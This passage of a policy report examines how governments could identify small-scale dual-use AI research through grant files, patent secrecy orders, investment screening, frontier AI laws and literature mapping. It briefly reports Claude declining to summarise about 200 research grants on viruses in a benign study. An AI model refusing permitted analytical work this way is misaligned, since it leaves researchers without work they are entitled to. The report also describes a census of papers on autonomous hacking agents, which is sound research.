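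Half of the papers with Chinese partners involved defence-linked institutions, but the totals don't show what share of all defence-funded papers had such partners. A count of papers also doesn't distinguish research on drone swarms from research on battery chemistry, so a list of the counted papers would not be a list of dangerous research. Supporters of the committee could reply that the subject hardly matters, because a Pentagon grant should not pay for any work with a Chinese weapons laboratory. That is a reasonable view for someone worried about a rival's military.

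### Foreign gifts and contracts

The defence files cover people who seek defence money, but Section 117 of the Higher Education Act also applies to universities that don't. A university with federal support must report to the Education Department any gifts from and contracts with a foreign source that total $250,000 or more in a calendar year. It files these reports twice a year through an online portal.

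The reports give amounts, dates and the country the money came from. Universities must also describe any conditions on a gift, such as setting up a research centre or hiring for a particular post. A Chinese company that paid for a new AI laboratory would therefore appear, and the description might show what the laboratory was for. A $100,000 contract for a sensitive model would not appear unless the same source had paid for other things that year. Only universities have to report, so the portal leaves out professors' private consulting fees and all foreign investment in startups. Some universities have failed to report money they should have, but that is more a matter of evasion than of how the portal works.

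An analyst could use these reports to find institutions with large foreign sponsors, and then look for the laboratories that the sponsors fund. The reports are less useful for finding work on a particular technology, because a contract labelled "research" might cover a language model or a study of rice.

### Why the reviews miss dangerous capabilities

All of these records describe money, people and partners far better than they describe what the research makes possible. For example, two university teams might apply for defence grants. One wants to build a model that designs proteins for viruses. Its members have no foreign funding, and all their co-authors are American. The other wants to count cars in traffic videos, and its leader once wrote a paper with someone at a listed university. The matrix would require mitigation only for the traffic project, so if officials sorted their repository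 by risk, that project would rank above the virus model.

The department designed the matrix to reduce the chance that someone will misappropriate its research, so leaving out the subject of the research is not a mistake. It becomes a problem only if officials use the ratings for a different purpose. The University of Rochester's *Federal Agency Risk Reviews of Fundamental Research Projects* compares agencies' criteria and shows that at least one other agency considers whether the research is in a critical or emerging field. It lists "N/A" for the Pentagon on that criterion.

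The Federation of American Scientists argues that the whole system should shift its attention from university staff and their partnerships to risky technologies, and to the private sector, where most patented or sensitive technology originates. In *Federal Research Security Policies*, a report for Congress, Blevins (2025) mentions that lawmakers could take the more modest step of naming research fields, such as quantum, that deserve closer scrutiny. But naming a field is as imprecise as putting a broad entry on a technology list, and reviewers would still need a way to tell the virus model from harmless work.

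The Pentagon is better placed than most funders to inventory the dual-use AI research it pays for, because the proposals it receives already contain technical plans. It could use software to find proposals that mention, for example, viral training data, then ask the programme officer responsible for each one the factual questions that the biology attestations leave out. Programme officers usually know the field and already read progress reports. This would take less work than building a new reporting system, but it would cover only research the Pentagon funds.

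Ratings based on personal connections could also be biased. GAO's *Research Security* (2026) recommends that agencies assess their safeguards against discrimination in these reviews. If reviewers look harder at researchers with Chinese names, more of those researchers will have entries in the repository, and a list compiled from it would repeat the bias.

### Inventions under secrecy orders

Patent secrecy review examines patent applications, so it can reach inventors who have never applied for a defence grant. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the US Patent and Trademark Office screens applications and lets defence agencies inspect any whose publication might harm national security. If an agency decides that publication would do so, the office issues a secrecy order, which stops the patent from being granted and forbids the inventor to disclose the invention. The order lasts up to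 a year, and the agency can have it renewed for as long as it thinks the national interest requires.

The government need not have funded the invention or have any claim to it. The screening takes place before applications become public, which is normally 18 months after filing. Inventors can't simply file in another country instead, because for an invention made in the United States they generally need a licence to apply abroad until six months after their US filing. Britain's patent office can similarly prohibit publication of an application that might endanger national security.

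About 6,000 US secrecy orders were in effect at the end of fiscal year 2022, according to government figures that the Federation of American Scientists collects. Most were renewals of orders from earlier years. The patent office receives more than half a million applications annually, so very few inventors receive a secrecy order. These totals do not show how many orders concern AI.

A patent application is also more informative about the technology than anything in the matrix. The inventor has to explain the invention well enough for a specialist to reproduce it, which a grant applicant never has to do. But the screen covers only what people try to patent. Many software companies prefer to keep their code secret, and US courts have made abstract algorithms hard to patent. A university team that plans to give its model away may see no point in applying.

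### The three projects in the defence files

Project A's laboratory has a life-science grant from a different agency, so the Pentagon may have no file on its biological design tool. If the laboratory added a defence grant, the Pentagon would have its proposal, details of its members' other funding and affiliations, and eventually papers citing the grant number. The security review would probably require no mitigation unless someone on the team had a problematic partner or funding source. If a foreign company gave the university $300,000 for the work, the Education Department would learn of the payment, but perhaps not of the tool. A patent application for one of the designed enzymes would go through the secrecy screen, almost certainly without receiving a secrecy order.

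These sources contain almost nothing about the drone startup in project B, even though its product is the most obviously military of the three. The startup has no defence grant and is far too small to have to report its own research to DTIC. Section 117 does not apply to companies, so it would not require disclosure of a foreign investor. A patent application for the startup's target recognition method might well interest a defence reviewer, but the founders treat the code as a trade secret. The government would learn more if the startup won one of the Pentagon's small-business grants, because it would then have to describe its technology and its owners.

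What defence funders know about project C depends on who pays the supervisor. If the student works on a professor's defence grant for computer security, the proposal may describe in general terms an agent that finds software flaws, and the published paper should carry the grant number. The security review covers only people the university considers essential to the project, so it would include the professor but perhaps not the student. If the student pays for the rented model out of a scholarship, none of these offices would have a record of the agent before it appeared online.

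## Finding the work of small firms

A startup that takes no public grant and exports nothing may never have to tell a government what it is researching. Project B is such a company, though officials would have some record of it. A US startup that sells shares to private investors generally files a short public notice, Form D, with the Securities and Exchange Commission. The form lists the company's address, its directors and the amount it is raising, but includes little about its technology beyond its industry, so project B would look like thousands of other technology companies.

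Tax files can contain more detail, because a British company that claims tax relief for research must describe its main projects, including the technical advance it is attempting. But confidentiality rules largely prevent the tax authority from sharing those descriptions, and companies that don't claim the relief don't submit any. To learn more, a government has to compel companies to answer or make answering a condition of something they want.

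### Compulsory surveys

The broadest US power to question companies comes from the Defense Production Act of 1950, which helps the government steer industry towards defence needs. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security has used it to survey whole industries. Companies that receive a questionnaire must answer, whatever their size and whoever funds their research. Most of the act lapses unless Congress periodically renews it.

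President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI told Commerce to use this power on AI developers. The bureau ran a pilot survey in January 2024, according to Baker Botts' *U.S. Government Proposes Reporting Requirements*, and proposed a permanent rule that September. According to Akin's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters*, the rule would have applied to companies that trained a model with more than 10^26 operations or had a computing cluster with fast connections between its machines and a capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second. These companies would have reported every quarter, also covering their plans for the next six months. The bureau would then have sent follow-up questions about development work, cybersecurity and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do harm.

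A cluster at the threshold speed would need about 12 days at full capacity to perform 10^26 operations. If project B owned eight H100 chips, each performing roughly 10^15 operations a second, it would need about 400 years. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) estimated that no more than 15 companies exceeded either threshold.

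The bureau had not issued a final rule when President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. *Position* (2025), a paper on the release of small research models, lists the order among several safety measures defeated by criticism of their effect on innovation. But the survey power comes from Congress, not the order. While that power is in force, Commerce could send a different questionnaire to, for example, every company that makes target recognition software.

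A survey of small firms would need their addresses, so officials would need a partial inventory before they could start. They could begin with known contractors and grant winners, then ask each to name its suppliers, customers and competitors. Within a round or two, some firm would probably name project B's founders as competitors. The student in project C has no customers or competitors, so the survey would be much less likely to reach them.

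### British investment screening

Most startups need investors, so the British government can obtain information about them through the National Security and Investment Act 2021. Anyone acquiring more than 25% of a company's shares or votes must notify the government beforehand if the company carries out certain activities in one of 17 sensitive sectors. According to White & Case's *UK FDI*, the notices go to the Investment Security Unit in the Cabinet Office. The rule applies to buyers of any nationality, and a deal completed without the required approval is legally void.

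AI is one of the 17 sectors, but the category covers only three uses: advanced robotics, cybersecurity, and identifying or tracking objects, people or events. A British project B would fall under the last, and there is no minimum size. If a fund wanted 30% of the company, the government would receive a description of its owners and its product, probably for the first time. Nobody would have to file anything if three funds took 15% each, or if the founders lived off savings or early sales.

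The government received 1,324 notifications in the year to March 2026, up 15% from the year before, according to Clifford Chance's *NSIA Annual Report 2025-26* (2026). Of these, 1,135 were mandatory, 147 were voluntary and 42 were retrospective. The retrospective notifications came mostly from parties who had completed a deal and then found that it needed approval. They equal about 4% of the mandatory notifications, which is a minimum estimate of how often parties miss the requirement to notify, because those who never discover their mistake don't file.

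Very few deals raise concerns. Bristows' *NSIA report no 5* counts 54 detailed reviews among the 1,220 notified acquisitions that officials looked at, plus six reviews of unnotified deals that officials found by monitoring the market. Goodwin's *UK National Security and Investment Regime* (2026) reports nine final orders, one of which blocked an acquisition. The hundreds of filings that raised no concerns may be more useful for an inventory than the nine orders, because each filing describes a company in a sensitive field.

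Few of these companies are likely to be AI startups, because defence accounted for 58% of the notifications. AI ranked fifth among the sectors in 2022–23 and then dropped out of the top five for the next two years, according to Mondaq's *The Year in Review*. The number of AI startups may fall further. Katten, a law firm, says the government confirmed changes to the mandatory regime earlier in 2026, and Goodwin describes reforms that would narrow the AI category while widening others, such as data centres.

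If project A's laboratory formed a company around its biological design tool, the company might fall under a separate sector, synthetic biology. A university that only licenses a tool has no duty to notify, but ministers can still intervene, as they did in July 2022 when they stopped the University of Manchester from licensing vision-sensing technology to a company in Beijing. Project C's agent would come under cybersecurity, but only once the student had a company and an investor wanted more than a quarter of it.

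### US screening, inward and outward

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), an interagency body chaired by the Treasury, screens foreign investors. It can review takeovers and smaller stakes that give a foreign investor a board seat or confidential technical information at a company with critical technology. Most filings are voluntary. Filing is mandatory mainly when the company would need an export licence to share its technology with the investor, or when a foreign government has a substantial interest in the investor.

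This ties the screening to the control lists, which contain few AI entries. A foreign fund that wants a board seat would probably have to file if the State Department's weapons rules cover project B's software, but it could usually invest without telling anyone if the software is on no list. An American fund never has to file, so CFIUS would learn nothing about project B if its funding were purely domestic, whereas British officials might under their system.

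US outbound investment rules, in force since January 2025, require Americans to notify the Treasury of some investments in Chinese companies that work on AI, chips or quantum technology, and prohibit others. They prohibit investment in AI designed exclusively for military use and require notification for some less sensitive systems, including AI intended for cybersecurity or for controlling robots, even when the model is small. An American investor would therefore have to check the rules before backing a Chinese version of project B, and for some dual-use products would have to describe the company to the Treasury. The rules require no such report on the real project B unless it expands into China. Oddly, the US government therefore asks for more information about what small Chinese AI companies are building than about what their American equivalents are building.

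### Small-business research grants

The most detailed federal files on small companies come from two grant programmes, Small Business Innovation Research (SBIR) and Small Business Technology Transfer (STTR). They have put more than $81 billion into over 34,000 companies since 1982, according to the University of Washington's *Trump signs SBIR/STTR reauthorization bill into law* (2026). Applicants must explain their technology and how they would carry out the work. The government publishes each winner's name, the amount awarded and a short abstract, so an analyst could search the abstracts for drone vision or protein design in an afternoon.

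The programmes' legal authority lapsed on September 30, 2025, and President Trump signed a renewal through 2031 on April 13, 2026. During the lapse, agencies could not make new awards, and new files largely stopped coming in. Any inventory that relies on grant applications has this weakness, because the government learns about companies only while it has money to offer them.

Under the *Small Business Innovation and Economic Security Act*, which renewed the programmes, agencies must judge whether an applicant "presents a security risk for any reason". They examine its cybersecurity, patents, employees and owners. Crowell & Moring's *SBIR/STTR Programs Reauthorized After Six-Month Lapse* lists the factors the act adds, including affiliations with organisations in countries of concern, investors from those countries, and technology licences. Agencies also check applicants against eight federal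 watchlists and must tell rejected companies why, according to GovWin IQ's *SBIR/STTR Reauthorized*. They can also consult the intelligence agencies.

The law firm Wiley argues in *SBIR/STTR Reauthorization Brings New Opportunities and Obligations to Consider* that much of this formalises what agencies were already doing. GAO reported in November 2024 that agencies had identified foreign risks among applicants, but that some lacked clear procedures for their checks. If one agency records investors' nationalities and another doesn't, a combined search would make the more careful agency's companies look riskier.

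Like the Pentagon's university reviews, these checks concentrate on people and money. Unlike a university, though, a small company may have no business beyond the technology in its proposal, so a file on the company is nearly a file on the project. If project B applied for a grant, officials would have its technical plan and the names of its owners, investors and key staff. But applying is voluntary. Founders with enough venture money may decide that a long application isn't worth their time, and those with a Chinese investor have another reason not to apply.

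### Laws and bills on frontier AI

Almost all laws written specifically for AI are designed to exempt small developers from any duty to report.

| Law or bill | What brings a developer in | What the developer must provide |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A model trained with over 10^26 operations, with extra duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Transparency and incident reports, plus a published safety framework from large developers |
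| EU AI Act | A general-purpose model, with extra duties if it poses systemic risk | Technical documentation and a summary of training data, plus risk assessments for the largest models |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 version | A model trained with over 10^26 operations, with extra duties based on revenue and spending | Transparency and incident reports, plus registration and yearly audits for large developers |
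| MONITOR Act | An advanced model | An application for approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | A frontier model | Safety frameworks, incident reports and access for government evaluators |

Under California's law, any frontier developer must report a serious incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the danger is imminent, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. Only large frontier developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, which Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* defines as those that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. New York and Illinois have also enacted frontier laws, and the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups all three as laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. New York's bill, as the legislature passed it in 2025, exempted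 universities doing academic research.

The EU's act has no general exemption for small companies, though it lightens some of their paperwork. It does exclude some of their work on other grounds. Project B would be outside the act because a model that only recognises vehicles is not general-purpose, and because the act doesn't apply to systems built exclusively for military use. Project A's laboratory could rely on the exclusion for models developed and used solely for scientific research.

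In Washington, three proposals were before Congress in early December 2026. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, find that all three share a basic structure, with a new regulator in the Commerce Department, evaluations of advanced models, and a power to block dangerous ones. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a model's release. Under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators would also test models before a company used them internally, so the government could learn of work that had not left the laboratory, but only at frontier developers. Most of the measures would take 18 months to start. The bill's sponsors likewise present it as a law for "frontier labs" in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026).

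The FRONTIER Act defines size most precisely. According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of the July version, a developer counts as large if it has more than $50 million in revenue and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development, measured over three years. Only large developers would have to register, and *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that registration includes disclosing who owns the company. The resulting public register of AI developers would probably be very short. The bill would let the regulator raise the thresholds by rule but not lower them, so if small models became more dangerous, officials would have to go back to Congress to get the thresholds lowered.

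The July bill is less clear about small firms that retrain large models. It counts both the original training and any later "substantial modification" towards the threshold of 10^26 operations. If project B's founders downloaded a model that was already over that threshold and retrained it heavily to interpret drone video, their company of four employees could arguably become a frontier developer and would have to publish a report on the model before deploying it. The regulator would decide what counts as substantial. A broad definition might cover hundreds of small firms by accident, while a narrow one would cover almost none.

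### Asking suppliers about their customers

Small AI companies buy computing power from cloud providers and model access from other AI companies. There are far fewer of these suppliers than customers, so a government could put the reporting duty on the suppliers.

Legislators have tried this for large-scale computing. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have regulated computing providers as well as developers. A bill in the previous U.S. Congress would have put cloud services under the same new office as frontier models and advanced chips. In January 2024, Commerce also proposed that cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report any customer among them that trained a large model with potential for malicious cyber use. That proposal would not have covered Project B, because it is American and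 its training runs are small.

A lower threshold would cover the firm's account, but the report might contain little useful information. A cloud company knows who pays the bill, which chips they rent and for how long. It can't normally tell whether the customer is training on drone footage or photographs of cats. A model vendor sees more, because customers send it their instructions. In project C, the vendor would receive many requests to look for flaws in software, but a company testing its own products would send similar ones.

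The main privacy objection is that someone would have to read what these customers send to tell them apart. Prompts can contain trade secrets, medical details or unpublished research, and requiring companies to pass them on would turn a commercial service into a channel for government surveillance of people who are not suspected of anything. US law already restricts companies from disclosing customers' stored communications without legal process, although how it applies to chatbot conversations is not entirely settled.

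Supporters can reply that a supplier need not hand over any prompts. It could ask business customers a few questions when they open an account, such as whether they are building software for military targeting, and report only the "yes" answers. Or it could report only accounts that its misuse checks had flagged and an employee had reviewed. Officials would then need a court order or subpoena to see anything more.

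Those limits answer a good part of the objection, but they weaken the inventory. With the questionnaire, the supplier becomes another collector of attestations, which depend on the honesty of the people making them. Reports of flagged accounts depend on how cautious the supplier is. US banks, casinos, money transfer companies and other financial businesses filed about 4.6 million reports of suspicious transactions in fiscal year 2023, and they risk penalties for failing to report. AI suppliers facing similar penalties might also report anything doubtful, and project C's student would then be one name among a great many legitimate security researchers. Customers who object can also switch to an open-weight model that they run themselves.

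Supplier reports therefore seem better suited to warnings about particular accounts than to a list of who is working on what.

### Whether to exempt small firms

Anthropic's *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework* would exempt startups and very small companies on the basis of revenue or research spending. The original sponsors of the FRONTIER Act also wanted to spare smaller innovators, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, 2026). The case for exemption is strong when the duties are heavy, because a yearly audit or a safety framework takes a certain amount of work even at a very small company. At project B, it would take a founder away from the product for weeks. Most small AI companies are also doing nothing hazardous, so officials would spend much of their time on reports about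 AI for invoices and customer service.

One alternative is to regulate how people use AI instead of regulating its developers. Carnegie Endowment (2025) warns that such rules can be just as onerous as rules for developers, and often more so. They might be especially hard on small firms, because the law usually treats a startup that builds on someone else's model as a user.

Critics of the exemptions object first to how lawmakers measure size. *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet*, an essay on the draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act, points out that a revenue test exempts well-funded developers with nothing to sell yet, such as Safe Superintelligence, founded by the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever. The July bill kept a revenue test, so a company could spend $10 billion on AI and still fall outside the large tier if it had no sales. Measuring spending instead of revenue would fix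 this.

It would do nothing about project B, which is small by any measure. The objection here is that compute and spending don't reliably indicate what a specialised tool can do, so an exemption based on them excludes both harmless and hazardous companies.

Both sides have a point, but they are mostly arguing about different burdens. The arguments for exempting small firms apply to audits and safety frameworks, but much less to a one-page annual notice that gives the company's name, its owners, what the tool does and who can get it. A company could complete the notice in an hour or two, and the government could require it based on type of work instead of company size, much as Britain does for investments.

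The rule would have to cover a narrow type of work. If it covered "software that identifies people or vehicles for military targeting", nearly every startup could see at once that it had nothing to file, whereas "computer vision" would include companies that make video doorbells. Some founders would still never hear of the rule, as the retrospective British filings suggest. To find out how many, Commerce could try the form once, as a compulsory survey of a single field, before Congress made it permanent. It could then compare the replies with the companies already identified from grant files and investment filings, and count those that should have answered but did not.

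## Mapping research from papers, patents and grants

Most research papers, patent applications and grants leave a public record. A government can use these records to map much of a research field without questioning researchers, but it learns only what they chose to write down, usually for readers with no interest in security.

### How to build a map

The first choice is which databases to use. Scopus, run by the publisher Elsevier, covers mostly peer-reviewed work. OpenAlex is free and has more than 245 million publications. Patents generally show a later stage of development than papers, and *Monitoring Transformative Technological Convergence Through LLM-Extracted Semantic Entity Triple Graphs* (2025) treats preprints, which authors post before peer review, as early signs of a technology and patent applications as evidence that it is maturing. Grant abstracts can appear earlier than either,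 because many agencies publish them when a project starts.

Analysts then have to separate relevant documents from the rest. They can write search queries or train a classifier, which is software that learns from labelled examples how to sort new ones. Recall is the share of relevant documents that the method finds, and precision is the share of the documents it finds that are relevant. Both depend on the definition of relevance, and researchers have not agreed on one even for AI as a whole. *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* (Hung, 2025) cites a comparison in which different search strategies produced collections of AI papers that differed substantially in size and content.

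The next step is to connect each document to an institution. This is tedious because authors write the name of the same laboratory in several ways, and some give no usable address. Only about 51% of the AI publications in OpenAlex have affiliation data, according to Hung. Analysts cannot assign the rest to a country or laboratory without first finding the missing addresses, though they could recover many of them from the papers themselves.

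Experts should then check a sample, as RAND's experts did when they scored biological tools. The sample should include documents that the search rejected, because checking only the hits reveals false alarms but not misses. The map's contents need regular updates, and so do its search terms, since a query written in 2020 would not include "language-model agent".

### The European Commission's TIM Dual-Use system

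The Commission's Joint Research Centre and the University of Liège developed such a map in 2020. *The TIM Dual-use dashboard* (Sevini, Caponetti and colleagues, 2025) explains how it searches more than 102 million documents: abstracts from Scopus, patents from over 90 authorities, and descriptions of EU-funded research projects. The Joint Research Centre reports more than 77,000 of these projects, some with partners outside the EU. The records go back to 1996, and the centre updates them every six months.

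TIM Dual-Use has 384 search queries, most of them derived from the EU's control list. Each combines keywords with the operators AND, OR and NOT. The query on avian influenza, for example, returns documents that mention the virus and at least one laboratory term, such as "replication", but excludes any that mention both "epidemiology" and "outbreak". The exclusion removes reports on ordinary outbreaks, but it would also remove a laboratory study whose abstract used both words.

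The results appear on a dashboard that lists documents, countries, organisations and up to 1,000 authors. Network graphs show who works with whom, with thicker lines between organisations that share more documents. A licensing official could see in a few minutes which universities publish most on a certain kind of sensor, and with which foreign partners. But an organisation can appear under several names, as the Joint Research Centre does in its own system, and a user who selects only one of them will miss some of its work.

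In 2021 the University of Liège and King's College London tested the queries and rewrote many of them. They found that adding required words to a query makes its results more relevant but loses documents that use different words. They also found that titles and abstracts rarely mention the technical parameter, such as the strength of a material, that often distinguishes a controlled item from an ordinary one. Better queries cannot solve this problem, so a technical expert always has to assess the results. The system's 2023 user guide, Sevini and Caponetti's *TIM Dual-use web-platform*, calls the queries "not exhaustive" and a compromise between breadth and reliability.

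Six of the queries are specifically about AI, covering AI chips, hazard detection, autonomous weapons, genetic algorithms, machine learning and swarms. The control list offered little to draw on, so the designers chose the keywords themselves. They kept queries for emerging technologies broad because nobody yet knows all the possible uses. The machine learning keywords include "drone" and "missile", but also "blockchain" and "nuclear power". A paper on using AI to maintain power stations could well match, while a paper on recognising vehicles from above might not if its abstract doesn't mention drones. None of the AI or biotechnology queries is specifically about protein design.

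Sevini and colleagues intend the system mainly for finding collaborations that may need an export licence and deciding which institutions need advice. It would be an incomplete inventory because it lists documents rather than current projects and does not rate their risk. But it already does much of the tedious work of compiling one, and because the centre publishes its queries, another government could copy and improve them.

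### From computer-vision papers to surveillance patents

A map can also show how research is later used. *Computer-vision research powers surveillance technology* (Kalluri, Agnew and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than 19,000 papers presented at a leading computer-vision conference between 1990 and 2020, and more than 23,000 patents that cite them. The number of papers contributing to surveillance-related patents rose fivefold from the 1990s to the 2010s. The United States and China produced far more of these papers than any other country.

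The lead author told 404 Media, for *How the Surveillance AI Pipeline Literally Objectifies Human Beings*, that the team also read and hand-labelled a random sample of 100 papers and 100 citing patents. They found that 90% of the papers and 86% of the patents involved extracting data about people. Many papers referred to people as "objects", so a keyword search for "person" or "surveillance" could have missed those papers.

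A sample of 100 leaves a margin of error of about six percentage points for the papers, so the finding that most of them involve people is reliable. Its implications for security are less clear. Software that helps a car avoid pedestrians also extracts data about people. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Wake up call for AI* (2025) describes most of the patents as ones that "can be used" in surveillance, which does not show that anyone has used them that way. The fivefold rise is in the number of papers, and the conference itself grew a great deal over those decades.

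Patents cite earlier work so that examiners can judge whether an invention is new. The inventor, a lawyer or the examiner may have added the citation, so a cited paper is one that someone thought was relevant. The citation doesn't prove that the invention depended on the paper, that anybody built the invention, or that the researchers foresaw it.

Citations are more informative in bulk. If 30 surveillance patents cite the same laboratory's papers, officials have a good reason to look at its current work. These citations appear late, however, because a company may apply for a patent years after the cited paper was published, and the application normally stays confidential for another 18 months.

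### Counting grants

*Spurring Science* (Schoeberl and Dohmen, 2023), a CSET study, examined 235,692 competitive research grants that US federal agencies awarded between 2017 and May 2023. It counted 19,459 grants for AI. Companies received 23% of these, compared with 6% of the grants in all other fields.

The researchers then found 61% of the companies in Crunchbase, a commercial business database. Of those, 78% had 100 employees or fewer, and 20% had ten or fewer. The true shares may be higher because Crunchbase is more likely to leave out small companies. Grant records are therefore a reasonable place to look for small AI firms that have taken federal money.

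The researchers relied on a commercial classification that puts AI and image processing in a single field. They checked 200 records from the whole grant database by hand and judged them reliable enough for studying broad trends. But they did not break the 19,459 AI grants down by topic, so that total includes work on crop yields as well as drones. An inventory would have to search those grants for dual-use research.

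The share of grants counted as AI depends heavily on the definition. Schoeberl and Dohmen classed 2% of NIH's grants as AI, while a newer study, *An Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in NIH Funded Research* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026), found AI in 15.9% of 58,746 NIH projects from 2025, or roughly 9,300. The use of AI in medicine has certainly grown, but the two studies also count different things. A cancer study that uses AI to read scans, for example, may not belong to the field of AI.

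### A census of hacking agents

Some fields are small enough for people to read every paper. In *Recognition Without Mitigation*, Happe and Cito (2026) tried to find every paper since 2023 that presents a language-model agent able to carry out cyberattacks on its own. Their Scopus search returned 215 candidates, of which 35 qualified. Because Scopus misses many preprints, they also checked later work that cited two early papers, and this added 19 more for a total of 54. Scopus alone would have missed about a third of the papers, which matters for TIM Dual-Use because it takes its papers from Scopus.

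One of the two researchers and two language models coded each paper on 11 ethical questions, and both researchers reviewed every disagreement. They found that 57% of the papers acknowledged that the agent could be misused, but only 15% reported a concrete step to prevent it. By contrast, 91% described precautions to protect the experiment, such as running the agent in an isolated environment.

Half of the papers released something an attacker could use directly, with 39% publishing the code and another 11% publishing the prompts but not the full code. Of the rest, 7% withheld the code for security reasons or restricted access to it, and 43% did not mention availability. These facts are useful for an inventory because they can be taken from the papers without estimating risk. However, some authors may have taken precautions they did not report.

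### Language models as classifiers

Two people can read 54 papers but not a whole country's research. Language models could do the first reading, but no one has yet tested them convincingly on dual-use research.

The closest example of such mapping is *The Biosecurity Blind Spot*, by Sharma, Singh and colleagues (2026). They searched the titles and abstracts of 52,713 biology preprints from 2024 and 2025 for terms from US policy and an international control list, which left 2,361. They then had GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, score the newest 1,000 three times, from 0 to 5 on each of 17 criteria. They flagged the 232 preprints that averaged at least 3 on at least one criterion, 114 of them on the criteria for dual-use research of concern.

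GPT-4.1 gave scores close to zero to 500 preprints that had not passed the keyword search, so it could at least recognise plainly irrelevant research. But Sharma and colleagues did no large-scale check against human judgement, so nobody knows how many of the 232 an expert would have flagged. The repeated scores agreed well enough for exploratory work on only eight of the 17 criteria, and for firm conclusions on none. A second model, gpt-oss-120b, gave the keyword-selected preprints an average score of 0.19, compared with 1.16 from GPT-4.1. A government that changed its model without adjusting the cut-off could therefore get a much shorter or longer list from the same research.

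Keyword filters can be just as sensitive. *A Biosecurity Agent for Lifecycle LLM Biosecurity Alignment* (2025) applied three levels of filtering to one collection of coronavirus papers to remove risky text from training data. The loosest removed 0.46% of the records, the middle one 20.87% and the strictest 70.40%.

Tests on other subjects give some idea of the errors to expect. *How the Misuse of a Dataset Harmed Semantic Clone Detection* (2025) used a model to check 179 software papers for a particular data flaw. The model flagged 174 of them, while the human reviewers eventually agreed on 128. The reviewer who could see the model's answers reported the flaw 76.5% of the time, compared with 69.8% for the reviewer who could not. With only two people, this difference may be chance, but it is a good reason to have experts judge a sample before they see the software's answers.

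Models can also miss relevant papers. In *Identifying Evidence-Based Nudges in Biomedical Literature with Large Language Models* (2026), the best setting found 72% of the relevant papers. When the researchers ran the model seven times on each paper and took a majority vote, every paper it selected was relevant, but it found only 12% of the relevant papers. These results come from particular models and prompts. Today's strongest models would probably do better on both tasks, but they still can't judge details that an abstract leaves out.

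Some models also refuse to process certain records. *Analysis of Potential Generative AI Use in Abstracts of KAKENHI-Funded Projects* (2026) used Anthropic's Claude to summarise 49,683 Japanese research grants for a study unrelated to security. Claude declined about 200 of them because they involved viruses or other potentially dangerous subjects. These were only 0.4% of the total, but they are the grants an inventory most needs. A better design would record each refusal and send the grant to a person instead of skipping it.

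### Why most of the alarms would be false

Even a good classifier can produce mostly false alarms when the target is rare. Suppose a country has 20,000 AI projects, of which 200 are of concern. A classifier with 90% recall finds 180 of them. If it also wrongly flags 5% of the other 19,800, it adds 990 harmless projects. The list then has 1,170 projects and a precision of about 15%, meaning that roughly 85% of the flagged projects are harmless.

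An ordinary test could easily hide this problem. On 100 sensitive projects and 100 harmless ones, the same classifier would flag 90 of the first group and five of the second, for a precision of 95%. Precision is higher in this test only because sensitive projects make up half of the sample.

Adding stages of review helps a great deal. The next table adds two, using invented rates. First, people read each flagged project's papers and code, which keeps 90% of the projects of concern and removes 90% of the false alarms. Officials then ask the remaining teams a few factual questions, which keeps 95% of the projects of concern and again removes 90% of the false alarms.

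| Stage | Projects left | Of concern | False alarms | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All projects | 20,000 | 200 | 19,800 | 1% | 100% |
| After the classifier | 1,170 | 180 | 990 | 15% | 90% |
| After expert reading | 261 | 162 | 99 | 62% | 81% |
| After questions to the team | 164 | 154 | 10 | 94% | 77% |

At 15 minutes each, one person could read the 1,170 files in about eight weeks, while reading all 20,000 would take nearly three years. The classifier is therefore useful even though most of the files it flags are false positives, as long as nobody treats its output as the inventory. The method's main advantage is that it doesn't require questioning researchers. The last stage gives this up, but only for 261 teams.

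Every stage also misses some relevant projects, and by the end 46 of the 200 have been lost. The calculation assumes that mistakes at one stage are unrelated to mistakes at another. If the experts read only the abstract that the software screened, a misleading phrase may lead to the same mistake at both stages, so the experts need the full paper, the code or the description of the training data. They also need to agree on what counts as a concern, which the reviewers in Greene and colleagues' study often did not.

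The classifier's settings can also be adjusted. Grant Witness's *Added NIH spending category predictions for recent grants* (2026) describes software that sorts grants into 342 categories. Its developers adjusted the cut-off for each category according to which related categories the software had also predicted. This greatly reduced false alarms in rare categories and slightly increased misses. Officials might accept more false alarms in a warning system so that it misses less, but they should accept more misses in a list that leads to restrictions so that it has fewer false alarms.

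Misses are harder to measure than false alarms. In the example, the classifier rejects 18,830 projects, of which 20 are of concern. If experts checked 500 of the rejected projects at random, they would have a 58% chance of finding none of the 20. When projects of concern are this rare, a sample containing none is weak evidence that the classifier missed none. A better estimate requires comparing the map with other records.

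### Work that leaves no public record

CSET's *Surveillance in the CV Literature* points out that published research excludes classified work and work that companies keep private. The second category may be growing. Hung cites research showing that AI specialists have been moving from American universities to technology companies, whose work is less likely to reach the databases. When a professor leaves for a startup, the map may show only that she has stopped publishing, just as it would if she had retired.

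Secret contracts are missing for a similar reason. CSET's map of the Chinese military's suppliers relied on announced awards, but an agency that wants to hide a supplier can choose not to announce the award, and the supplier's staff may have signed agreements not to publish.

Practical skill doesn't appear either, so two laboratories with similar publications may differ greatly in what they could build next month.

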